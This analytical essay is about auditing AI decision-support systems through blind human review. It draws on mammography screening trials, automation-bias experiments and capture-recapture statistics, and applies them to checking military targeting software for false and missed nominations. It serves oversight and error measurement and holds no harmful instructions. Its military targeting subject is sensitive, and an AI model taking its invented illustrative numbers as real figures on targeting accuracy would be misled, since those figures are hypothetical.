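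Altogether the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. In 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place, so it was in a sense right by accident, and an arbitrator who checked the marked spot would have found nothing. In another 24 the AI had marked the cancer correctly and marked nothing else. The remaining 24 were mixed, mostly with a correct mark among several misleading ones. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use but the arbitrators could see, and they may have been reassured when a shadow had not changed.

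Against these 93 mistakes, the arbitrators correctly overruled the AI 2,307 times when it flagged a woman without cancer. Without arbitration, the extra flags would have led to many unnecessary recalls. The arrangement nearly halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 142 per cent at one centre and 22 per cent at the other. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by about 40 per cent.

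Knowledge of the source can therefore also distort judgment during arbitration, even if the first readings were perfectly blind. Warren and colleagues could not conceal which cases involved the AI, because its marks were drawn on the images. A programme could try giving arbitrators the disputed location without saying who disputed it, but this would be difficult if people and software mark images in recognisably different ways, as they did here.

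### Do readers defer to AI or distrust it?

Some experimental evidence supports the fear that radiologists would follow a machine too readily. According to de Vries and colleagues' summary, Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that incorrect AI opinions swayed breast radiologists at every level of experience, and swayed the inexperienced most. Lehnen and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to hide the AI's results during the first reading, but some later evidence suggests otherwise.

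In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues in Strasbourg deliberately showed second readers the first reader's marks. Four radiologists each reviewed the images of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The researchers randomized whether the marks on a case came from an AI or from one of five other radiologists and, separately, whether to tell the reader which. They displayed all the marks as identical boxes.

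The second readers overturned the AI's errors more readily than human ones, which looks like the opposite of automation bias. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Revealing the first reader's identity also raised the share of errors that second readers corrected, from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent.

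Some of the AI's errors may have been easier to catch. The second readers corrected 63 per cent of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. The statistical model adjusted for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was. Despite the extra scrutiny, final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8 per cent) than with a person first (85.0 per cent), because this AI, at the threshold the researchers had chosen, raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI findings of cancer.

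Radiologists have shown both faults, sometimes in the same study. Researchers need biopsy results to tell whether a radiologist dismissed a false alarm or a cancer, and an army has no test as conclusive for most of its targets.

### What a silent run revealed

The companion to the London study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), used independent readings to check the software. It first compared the Google system with the original first readers of mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. Of the cancers found over 39 months of follow-up, the AI had caught 54 per cent and the first readers 44 per cent, but the AI raised slightly more false alarms. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, though it marked the precise spot in only 58 per cent of those.

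The system appeared ready. The researchers next ran it at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24 on 9,266 new cases, without showing its output to the people reading the mammograms. Within about two weeks they could see that the AI would have recalled far more women than the human first readers did. At one service it would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women, compared with 3.8 per cent for the first readers, and at the other 12.3 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent.

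The AI still ranked suspicious images above harmless ones about as well as before, but its threshold was out of date. The researchers had set it using mammograms from 2016. Since then, the services had acquired newer X-ray machines, on which the AI tended to flag more images, and human readers had begun recalling patients less often. After the researchers raised the threshold, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10.0 per cent.

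The researchers made this correction long before they could know which women would develop cancer. The human recall rate could serve as a benchmark because the AI had not influenced it. If the readers had seen the AI's flags, their own recall rate might have risen too, making the gap smaller and easier to explain away. This is perhaps the best argument in the screening literature for keeping some human decisions separate after a system has passed its tests. But the benchmark was crude. Rates varied a lot from week to week, and with only 73 cancers in the whole run, the researchers could not have detected a modest loss of accuracy. They also could not tell from the gap in recall rates whether the AI or the readers had changed, and in this case both had.

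### Radiologists who saw the AI's output

The strongest evidence against insisting on blind readers comes from another Swedish trial, MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI, as is usual. In the other, an AI first scored the images to determine whether one radiologist or two would read them, and it marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see.

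The second arrangement had no blinding and did at least as well. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women, and the control group had 1.76. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

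The result for interval cancers is based on 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and chance could account for the difference. The plausible values range from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to nearly a fifth more. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not large enough to show superiority. They set out to show that AI support is not appreciably worse, and they did.

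The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but needs interpretation. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78 per cent. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have become dangerous later, and the purpose of screening is to find those early, but others might never have caused trouble.

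Still, the result is better than we would expect if seeing the machine's opinion made radiologists careless. According to Lehnen and colleagues, the designers of MASAI showed radiologists the scores partly because they hoped for a "beneficial bias", with radiologists making fewer needless recalls when the score was low and looking more closely when it was high. This influence is an advantage if the machine is good enough.

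But the researchers could only discover this because they had a control group, in which radiologists read the mammograms of 52,872 women without any AI output. Those readings gave them a large reserve of independent human decisions to compare with the AI group's results. Whether the two radiologists in the control group could see each other's opinions doesn't matter for this purpose, since neither could see the AI's.

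MASAI's reserve was also temporary. The trial is complete, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. Once all the radiologists in a region see the AI's output, that region no longer has a control group. The trial's results apply to the software, X-ray machines and women of 2021 and 2022, and the London sites needed a new threshold after a similar change. A region that wants to know whether its AI still performs as well will need some readings made without it.

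### Better measurement and less certain outcomes

Good evidence supports blinding as a way to measure a reader, human or machine. English second readers agreed with more recalls when they could see the first reader's decisions, so their agreement was weaker evidence that the first reader was right. In Stockholm, separate readings let the researchers attribute each cancer to whichever reader had found it, and in London, separate readings revealed a badly set threshold within weeks.

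Whether blinding leads to better care is much less clear. The English improvement was small and may partly reflect differences between centres. The larger Dutch gain came from a programme without arbitration, and false alarms rose too. To settle the matter, researchers would need to randomly assign women to readers who could or could not see an AI's output, and none of these researchers did. MASAI compared visible AI with no AI, and comparing its results with those of the blind trials would mean comparing different software, thresholds and populations. Detection rose by 9.5 per cent in Lehnen and colleagues' blind arrangement and by 17.6 per cent in another German study they cite, in which radiologists used AI during their first reading, but the range of uncertainty around the higher figure includes the lower one.

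A programme can measure its AI while also using it. The Stockholm radiologists recorded their opinions before they saw any of the AI's output, so it could not influence those opinions. The panel then had all of the output when it decided whom to recall. Two radiologists still had to read every woman's mammograms, so the hospital did not get the reduction in work that MASAI achieved. A programme could get most of that reduction by having radiologists read blind for only a random sample of women.

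## Reviewing targets without seeing the machine's output

An army could likewise have people judge a random sample of cases blind and use their answers to check its targeting software. It would have to adapt the procedure, because an officer who receives a target folder can guess that a person or program thinks it contains a target, whereas a radiologist knows that most mammograms are normal. Fingerprint examiners have the same difficulty as the officer, and the FBI changed its methods because of it.

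### The Mayfield fingerprint

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators. The FBI ran them through its database and matched one to an American, Brandon Mayfield. Gische's *The Madrid Fingerprint Error* reports that an expert for the defence verified the match, but the Spanish police identified the print as that of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. According to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew the identification and apologised.

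Two more FBI examiners had confirmed the first one's finding. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, an international panel concluded that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" their work, and recommended blind verification. The laboratory then announced that it would mix in "decoy non-matches" so that a verifier could not assume that every pair of prints came from the same person. By 2011 it required blind verification in some cases, including those with a single identification, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI’s Progress Responding to the Recommendations*.

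Blind verification might not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. The defence expert had good reason to look for a mistake and still agreed with the FBI, probably because the prints really were alike. Forensic Resources quotes the inspector general's warning that a search of such a large database can find a "confusingly similar" print from the wrong person.

Targeting software can do the same with buildings. Suppose one harmless building in 10,000 closely resembles a rocket store, and the software scans 200,000 buildings. It will find about 20 of these lookalikes and send them to reviewers, who would otherwise seldom see one. The buildings will still look like rocket stores to reviewers who can't see the software's recommendation.

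### A protocol for target folders

Armed forces publish little about how they check target folders, so some may already practise a version of what follows. A workable blind review for an audit sample could have five steps:

1. A computer picks cases at random from everything the software has scored. It takes about as many rejected buildings as nominated ones, and takes many of the rejected ones from just below the threshold, because an obviously harmless building would give itself away.
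2. A clerk who will not judge the cases removes the scores, rankings and recommendations, along with any boxes or captions the software has added. The clerk also makes sure that the files on rejected buildings are as full as the rest.
3. A reviewer decides whether the building is a valid target under the current rules, or answers "cannot tell", and records the reasons and the evidence behind them.
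4. The system locks the judgment and only then shows the reviewer the software's output. The reviewer can add a comment but cannot change the original entry.
5. If the reviewer and the software disagree, an arbitrator examines the evidence for each answer without knowing which came from the software. The arbitrator also gets a few cases on which they agreed, because both can be wrong about the same building, as the school at Minab suggests.

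Removing everything the software contributed may be the hardest part. Reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how intelligence was derived, according to the NZ Herald. If a program wrote a sentence in an intelligence summary and nobody labelled it, the clerk will not know to take it out.

Staff can check the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which buildings the software nominated. Reviewers will often guess correctly even if the files contain no clues, because the software and human reviewers often pick the same buildings. Guesses about buildings that the reviewer considered harmless are a better test. If reviewers can still tell which of those the software nominated, the files probably contain clues.

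Most of these steps have precedents. The FBI laboratory adopted blind verification and announced the use of decoys, and many English screening centres hide the first reader's opinion from the second. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of arbitration for decisions such as medical diagnoses, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The Israeli army says that another party separately reviews each target and that an uninvolved unit examines strikes afterwards, but it does not say that either works without seeing Habsora's suggestion.

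Reviewers conducting an audit also need a way to have an attack suspended. If a reviewer concludes that a building still awaiting attack is a school, the army cannot leave that finding in a statistical file until the end of the month.

### What soldiers do with a machine's advice

The case for blind review is that seeing the machine's output changes people's judgments, so their agreement with it reveals little about how often it is wrong, and that people who judge without seeing it can supply this information.

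The military evidence that seeing a machine's output changes people's judgments is thinner than the many warnings about automation bias suggest. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then usually received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

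In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of 516 trials and rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent. In a comparison group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, the figures were 9.0 and 45.1 per cent. These percentages count all trials, including those in which that mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for someone in the comparison group.

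The figure for rejected advice may be too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet, but their count of 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the cadets should have received any AI advice (44 per cent of 1,180). Some of the apparent aversion may therefore come from cadets who kept an answer that the AI had agreed with. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own answers.

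The cadets answered before they saw any advice, as analysts do in a blind review. The low rate of automation bias is therefore encouraging for the disclosure step, but it may not apply to an analyst who starts with the machine's suggestion. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent), although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

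*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a more realistic setting. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information closed the gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

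This weakens the fear that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests, but the case for blind review is just as strong, because an officer who rejects a target partly because software proposed it has not judged independently either. If such officers reject 30 of 100 nominations, the army cannot tell how many of the 30 were bad and how many the officers would have approved from a colleague. Blind reviewers do not know which buildings the software nominated, so they cannot reject a building for that reason.

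Distrust of automation can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew had rejected the identification.

Comparing two sources of advice also does not show what people would have decided without any. Suppose that officers would approve 50 per cent of a set of strikes unprompted, 60 per cent if software recommended them and 70 per cent if a colleague did. In that comparison they would appear averse to the software, even though it had made them more willing to attack. People may also decide differently in the field. A reader commenting on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they were under scrutiny, and quoted the paper's mention of reports that operators in Gaza approved some suggestions in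 20 seconds. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched videos of a person approaching friendly soldiers with a weapon, a phone or a camera. The trainees were asked to shoot only if the person was clearly hostile. Some videos carried labels that appeared to come from an AI, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference. But the trainees knew that the labels could be wrong and could see for themselves what the person was holding, whereas an analyst assessing a warehouse cannot see through its roof.

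Civilian data suggest that AI advice has a modest effect on people's judgments. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer and faked videos. Their figures imply that seeing an AI's advice made people agree with it about five percentage points more often, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the extra agreement was no evidence that the AI was right.

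These experiments suggest that a machine's output can make people more willing to approve a target, less willing, or neither, depending on the people and the task. An army would have to test its own analysts, but if they responded like the Australian trainees, it could treat their ordinary decisions as independent without hiding the machine's output from them.

### What an approval rate leaves out

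It is only partly true that agreement reveals little about error. In an invented example, software has nominated 400 buildings, of which 300 are valid targets. One reviewer judges them blind, another tends to defer to the software, and a third distrusts it.

| Reviewer | Valid nominations approved | False nominations approved | Approval rate | Share of approvals that are correct | Share of rejections that are correct |
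|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blind | 270 | 20 | 73% | 93% | 73% |
| Deferential | 291 | 70 | 90% | 81% | 77% |
| Averse | 180 | 10 | 48% | 95% | 43% |

The deferential reviewer's approvals are the least reliable, but that reviewer's rejections are worth taking seriously. The averse reviewer's approvals are excellent evidence that the software was right, but more than half of that reviewer's rejections are mistakes. So a reviewer's agreement with the software can be informative if the army knows what kind of reviewer it has.

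Usually it does not know, and it cannot find out from the approval rate. If all 400 nominations were valid, the blind reviewer, who approves nine valid targets in ten, would have the same 90 per cent approval rate as the deferential reviewer.

### Working back to the machine's error rate

With a blind reviewer, staff can estimate how many nominations are false. Let *a* be the share of valid targets that the reviewer approves, *b* the share of harmless buildings that the reviewer wrongly approves, *A* the approval rate for the software's nominations, and *q* the share of those nominations that are false. Then *A* = *a*(1 − *q*) + *bq*, which gives

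$$q = \frac{a-A}{a-b}$$

For the blind reviewer in the table, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.2 and *A* is 0.725, so *q* is 0.175 divided by 0.7, which gives the correct figure of 25 per cent. Staff can measure *a* and *b* on old cases in which soldiers later searched the building. The method is much less reliable for reviewers who see the output, because their values of *a* and *b* can change with their trust in the software.

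The old cases may be too easy even for blind reviewers. If the software has picked out lookalikes, reviewers might approve half of its false nominations instead of a fifth. They would then approve 320 of the 400 buildings, and staff who still assumed that *b* was 0.2 would estimate the share of false nominations at 14 per cent when it was actually 25. To avoid this, the old cases should include buildings that similar software wrongly nominated.

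The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that blind review could miss many of the machine's errors. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, independent tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, while people who had seen its advice rejected it 80 per cent of the time.

The 80 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because those people were keeping a right answer they had already given, and they were nearly as reluctant to change a wrong one. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas tiebreakers chose it 71 per cent of the time. The AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases, so separate judgments with a tiebreaker were more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The researchers calculated this by combining existing judgments, so nobody has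 yet tried the rule on live decisions in these settings.

An army should be wary of copying the tiebreak for pre-strike review. The rule treats both kinds of error alike, and when the machine is wrong, it would let a second opinion overturn a correct objection about half the time. A commander could use tiebreakers to compile the statistics and still suspend an attack until someone has answered the first reviewer's objection with evidence.

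An alternative is to explain the machine's recommendation, and more detail did remove the aversion in the Israeli study. But an explanation can persuade people even when the recommendation is wrong. Berger and colleagues also compared separate judgments with 16 versions of explained advice. Separate judgments were more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. Blind review depends on reviewers who are good at the task, and the three worse results all involved fake hotel reviews, which people without help could barely tell from real ones (they were right 51 per cent of the time).

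### Withholding the recommendation at random

An army can measure the software's effect on its own staff by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses such an experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula scored each arrested person's risk from age and criminal history, then recommended that the judge either release them or demand cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases. The formula is far simpler than modern AI, but the method works for any recommendation.

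Slides by one of the researchers, Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, give the decisions in detail.

| Judge's decision and formula's recommendation | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge releases, formula recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge demands bail, formula recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

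Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent, but in these interim data it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. If the court had recorded only the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, nobody could have known that most of this agreement would have occurred without it.

The researchers could not observe what a person would have done on release if the judge had demanded bail, and an army would face a similar problem because it seldom learns what was inside a building that nobody nominated. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose that analysts judge 1,000 buildings with the recommendation and 1,000 without it, and that the army later establishes what every nominated building really was. The analysts nominate 170 valid targets and 30 harmless buildings with the recommendation, and 160 valid targets and 20 harmless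 buildings without it.

Nobody knows how many valid targets either group contained, but chance should have made the numbers about equal. Ten more valid nominations therefore mean about ten fewer missed targets. Showing the recommendation has gained ten valid targets at the cost of ten false nominations, and a commander can decide whether that is acceptable. (The invented numbers ignore sampling error, which would be large here.)

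The same records can be used to estimate how the software would perform alone, without ever letting it decide, because it produces a recommendation in every case. The estimate is only a range, because nobody will have checked the buildings that the software chose and analysts rejected. In Wisconsin the range was narrow enough for Ben-Michael and colleagues to conclude that the formula alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did.

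Randomly withholding the software's recommendations shows whether it improves its users' decisions on average, but provides only one judgment of each building. In blind review, a person and the machine judge the same building separately, so an arbitrator can ask which judgment was right and why.

The Wisconsin researchers used only first arrests, to reduce the chance that one decision would affect another. An army could face the same problem. An analyst who has seen the software's recommendation on a warehouse may apply it to the garage next door, so the army might have to randomise by district instead of by building. The army should also withhold the recommendation only while analysts are deciding what to nominate, and disclose it before anyone approves an attack, in case it gives a reason not to strike.

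### The limits of the mammography comparison

Targeting resembles breast screening in that two people can examine the same file without conferring, each can give a yes-or-no answer, and a third can settle their disagreements. The tendency of English second readers to go along with a colleague's recalls is probably not specific to breast screening, and officers may well do the same with a colleague's nominations.

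Targeting files vary more than breast-screening files do. A screening unit takes much the same X-ray views of every woman, and the AI does not choose which images the radiologists see. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns of military workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. Targeting software may also choose the evidence in the file.

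An army could measure how much the choice of evidence affects approvals by giving two groups of reviewers different files on the same nominations. One group would get the software's file with the scores removed, and the other would get a file that an analyst had built from the address alone. If the groups were equally skilled, and the first approved 80 per cent and the second 65 per cent, the 15-point difference would be due to the files. The second group would not necessarily be right, because the analyst might have missed something that the software found.

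Unlike a tumour, an armed group can also try to deceive the people and machines looking for it. If it notices that buildings with lorries outside at night are being attacked, it can start delivering by day, or send empty lorries to a bakery as a decoy. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* notes that adversarial data can distort an AI system's decisions in unpredictable ways. The same trick can fool human reviewers, so they and the machine may both make more errors while agreeing as often as before. Error rates from earlier cases would then be a poor guide, and the army would need to keep drawing new cases and checking some of them against fresh evidence.

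The enemy may also respond to an army's rules. Shereshevsky discusses stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that software recommends, but warns that such limits could encourage defenders to move their forces deeper among civilians.

Targeting rules can change much faster than the definition of cancer. A commander might decide on Monday that empty warehouses are no longer worth attacking, while the software continues to nominate them until engineers update it on Friday. Blind reviewers who apply the new rule will reject warehouses that the software identified correctly. Staff need to record which rules each judgment followed, and arbitrators need to separate disputes about what a building is from disputes about whether the army may attack it. Otherwise the error rate would seem to jump on Monday, even though the software was identifying warehouses as well as before.

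## Target nominations that start with people

Blind review can reveal targets that the machine never nominated only if staff include rejected buildings in the sample. Even then, it will miss any building that the software has not scored, such as a garage built last spring and missing from the database.

### Errors that nobody checks for

Medical statisticians call the wider problem verification bias. It arises when only selected cases get the definitive check, typically patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers illustrate it with an invented cancer study in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (2008). Of 500 patients who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five.

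Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. If the patients who weren't biopsied resemble those who were, there were about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan detected 57 per cent.

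An army may be worse off, because it might never check a building that the machine didn't nominate. It would then have no record of missed targets, and the machine would appear to have found every valid target. In the earlier example of 100 buildings, the machine nominated 16 of the 20 valid targets, but an army that checked only the nominations would score it at 16 out of 16.

Staff can still learn how many nominations are false by checking only nominations, if they check all of them or a random selection. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased when the result alone determines who gets checked, but not when other information about the patient plays a part. So an army that inspects only the sites it has attacked could underestimate how many nominations are false, because commanders presumably prefer to attack the nominations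 with the best evidence.

### Searching without a prompt

To learn what the machine misses, an army needs some people to look for targets themselves. No army seems to have published a design for this, but biologists who count animals from the air have one that would mostly work for targeting.

Schlossberg, Chase and Griffin (2016), in *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals*, describe a survey of elephants in Botswana. Two observers sat one behind the other and counted herds in the same strip of ground. An opaque cloth between them and separate intercoms kept each from knowing when the other had spotted something. The researchers compared photographs to identify the herds both had seen, and estimated that observers had detected only 76 per cent of the herds.

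A military version could start with a random draw of districts, so that analysts do not all search where the army already expects to find targets. Each analyst gets a district or a question, such as where an armed group repairs its vehicles, and searches the original sources with the machine's rankings switched off. For every nomination, the analyst records the place, its supposed function, the evidence and what first drew attention to it. A log of places searched without result is also useful, because it lets reviewers tell a building the analyst judged harmless from one nobody looked at.

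Meanwhile the machine covers the same districts, using intelligence from the same period. Staff seal both lists before anyone compares them. The seal also has to keep the analysts' findings from influencing the machine's list. If analysts save their findings in a shared database, the software may treat them as new intelligence and nominate the same buildings the next day. Someone who worked on neither list then matches the entries, and checkers compare each entry with the best available evidence without knowing where it came from.

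Matching the two lists is difficult. When Schlossberg and colleagues could not tell where one herd ended and another began, they treated elephants about 500 metres apart as separate herds. An army would need a similar rule for deciding whether a compound with three sheds is one target or three. It would also need an exception to the seal so that an analyst who finds a rocket ready for launch, or a clinic that somebody is about to attack, can tell the commander immediately. Staff can note the time and still score both lists as they stood then.

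### Contamination from automated tools

Keeping all automation out of such a search would be hard because Maven has replaced several older analysis systems and, Harper reports, more than 100,000 people use it. Analysts working from paper maps would also be a poor comparison, since nobody would have them find targets that way if the machine broke down.

A more workable test is whether a tool's output would have been different if the machine had assessed the building differently. A satellite photograph from a routine pass passes this test. Video from a drone that someone sent because the software had flagged the building is contaminated, even if the analyst sees only the raw footage. A search program may list reports by date, but it should not put first the reports that earlier users opened while compiling target folders, because those users may have been following the machine's suggestions.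 An analyst who saw last month's machine nominations for a district is also contaminated and should work on a different district.

Some tools pass the test but still cause shared errors. A program that translates intercepted calls may have no connection with the targeting software, but if both lists rely on it, a mistranslation can affect both. Gaps in coverage can also affect both lists. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns that sensor availability and enemy deception can skew the data behind decision-support systems. If satellites photograph the coast daily and the mountains once a week, people and software will both find less in the mountains.

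Staff could mark each human nomination as clean, doubtful or contaminated, then calculate the results with and without the doubtful ones. If the results barely differ, the doubtful nominations do not matter much.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts and a machine have searched the same districts. Checkers confirm that 60 of the analysts' 70 nominations and 200 of the machine's 250 are valid targets, and that 40 valid targets are on both lists. The machine therefore found 40 of the analysts' 60 valid targets, or two-thirds. If those 60 are typical of all the valid targets in the districts, the machine's 200 are two-thirds of the total, which is 300.

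In general, if people find *n*₁ valid targets, the machine finds *n*₂ and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{60\times 200}{40}=300$$

The lists contain 220 different targets between them, so about 80 are on neither. Biologists call the method capture-recapture because they first used it on animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

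The estimate is rough because it rests on only 60 human finds. Given sampling error, the machine's true share could be anywhere from about 54 to 77 per cent, and the total from about 260 to 370. False nominations also distort the estimate. If checkers had wrongly accepted the analysts' ten false nominations, and none of these were on the machine's list, it would have risen to 350.

Researchers have applied the method to much harder problems than counting fish. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, estimated deaths from the overlaps between hospital lists, an online survey and social media obituaries. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses population estimates to help reviewers decide when a document search has found enough. In *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological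 Knowledge*, software tracked 2,972 buffalo crossing a line in a video, and people reviewing the footage found about 680 more. A second person rechecked some clips to see how many animals the human reviewers had missed. But everyone worked from the same footage, so this check could not reveal buffalo outside the frame.

Targeting has a similar problem. The calculation assumes that a target on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. If people and the machine look in the same places, they will find many of the same targets, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. In the next example, half of the 400 valid targets are on open ground, where both searches work fairly well, and half are under trees or in basements.

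| | Valid targets | Machine found | People found | Both found | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open ground | 200 | 160 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Hidden | 200 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| All together | 400 | 200 | 60 | 42 | 286 |

Staff who used only the bottom row would conclude that the machine had found 70 per cent of the targets, when it had found half. Separate estimates for the two kinds of place give the right total, but the second estimate depends on only two targets that both searches found. With three, it would have been 133. Separating the groups also does not account for targets that neither search could find.

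Schlossberg and colleagues dealt with a milder version of this problem by including herd size in their model, because every observer was more likely to notice a large herd. Observers missed about a quarter of the herds but only 13 per cent of the elephants. An army might separately report the share of important targets that the machine finds, since missing a headquarters matters more than missing a shed.

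The opposite error is possible if analysts deliberately search where the machine is weak, which would make the overlap too small and the estimated total too high. But shared sources and habits seem the more likely problem, so it would be prudent to read "two-thirds" as "two-thirds at most".

Leads that pass from the machine to people are especially damaging. In *Recapture or Precapture?* (2014), Jones, Hickman and colleagues examined lists of problem drug users in England, where the criminal justice system refers some people to treatment. People referred this way were "precaptured", and their overlap between the lists can't be used to estimate how many users are on no list. Jones and colleagues compare it to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them as part of the second catch.

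In the example with 300 targets, suppose analysts hear about 25 of the machine's 200 finds. They would have found five of these anyway, but now they nominate all 25. Their list grows from 60 to 80 and the overlap from 40 to 60, so the estimated total falls to 267. Deleting the 25 from the human list alone would make the estimate too high, at 314. If staff know which targets leaked, they can remove them from both lists, which leaves 55 human finds, 175 machine finds and an overlap of 35. The estimate is then 275, and adding the 25 back gives 300. This works only if the leaked targets were about as easy for people to find as the machine's other targets.

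A third list, perhaps from captured documents, can help show whether the first two are independent, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. But a third list may not settle the question. Jones and colleagues had treatment, arrest and probation lists covering 192,551 people, and four statistical models fitted the overlaps perfectly. The models' estimates of the total number of drug users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them required knowing how people got onto each list, so an army has good reason to record what first led an analyst to each target.

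Even if nobody trusts the estimated total, the comparison identifies 20 confirmed targets that the machine missed, and engineers can study what those targets have in common.

### Sampling what the machine passed over

A more obvious way to look for missed targets is to randomly sample the buildings that the machine did not nominate. Lawyers do this with an elusion test when software helps them find the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. They take a random sample of only the documents that the process has set aside, to estimate how many relevant ones were missed. They may also use a control set, a random sample that experts label and the software does not learn from. The software company kCura, in *Control Sets*, compares it to a pop quiz.

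Random sampling has an advantage over the two-list method because it does not assume that people and software miss targets independently of each other. But it needs very large samples when targets are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" in the legal business on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is narrow enough if a third of the documents are relevant, but too wide for valid targets, which are much rarer.

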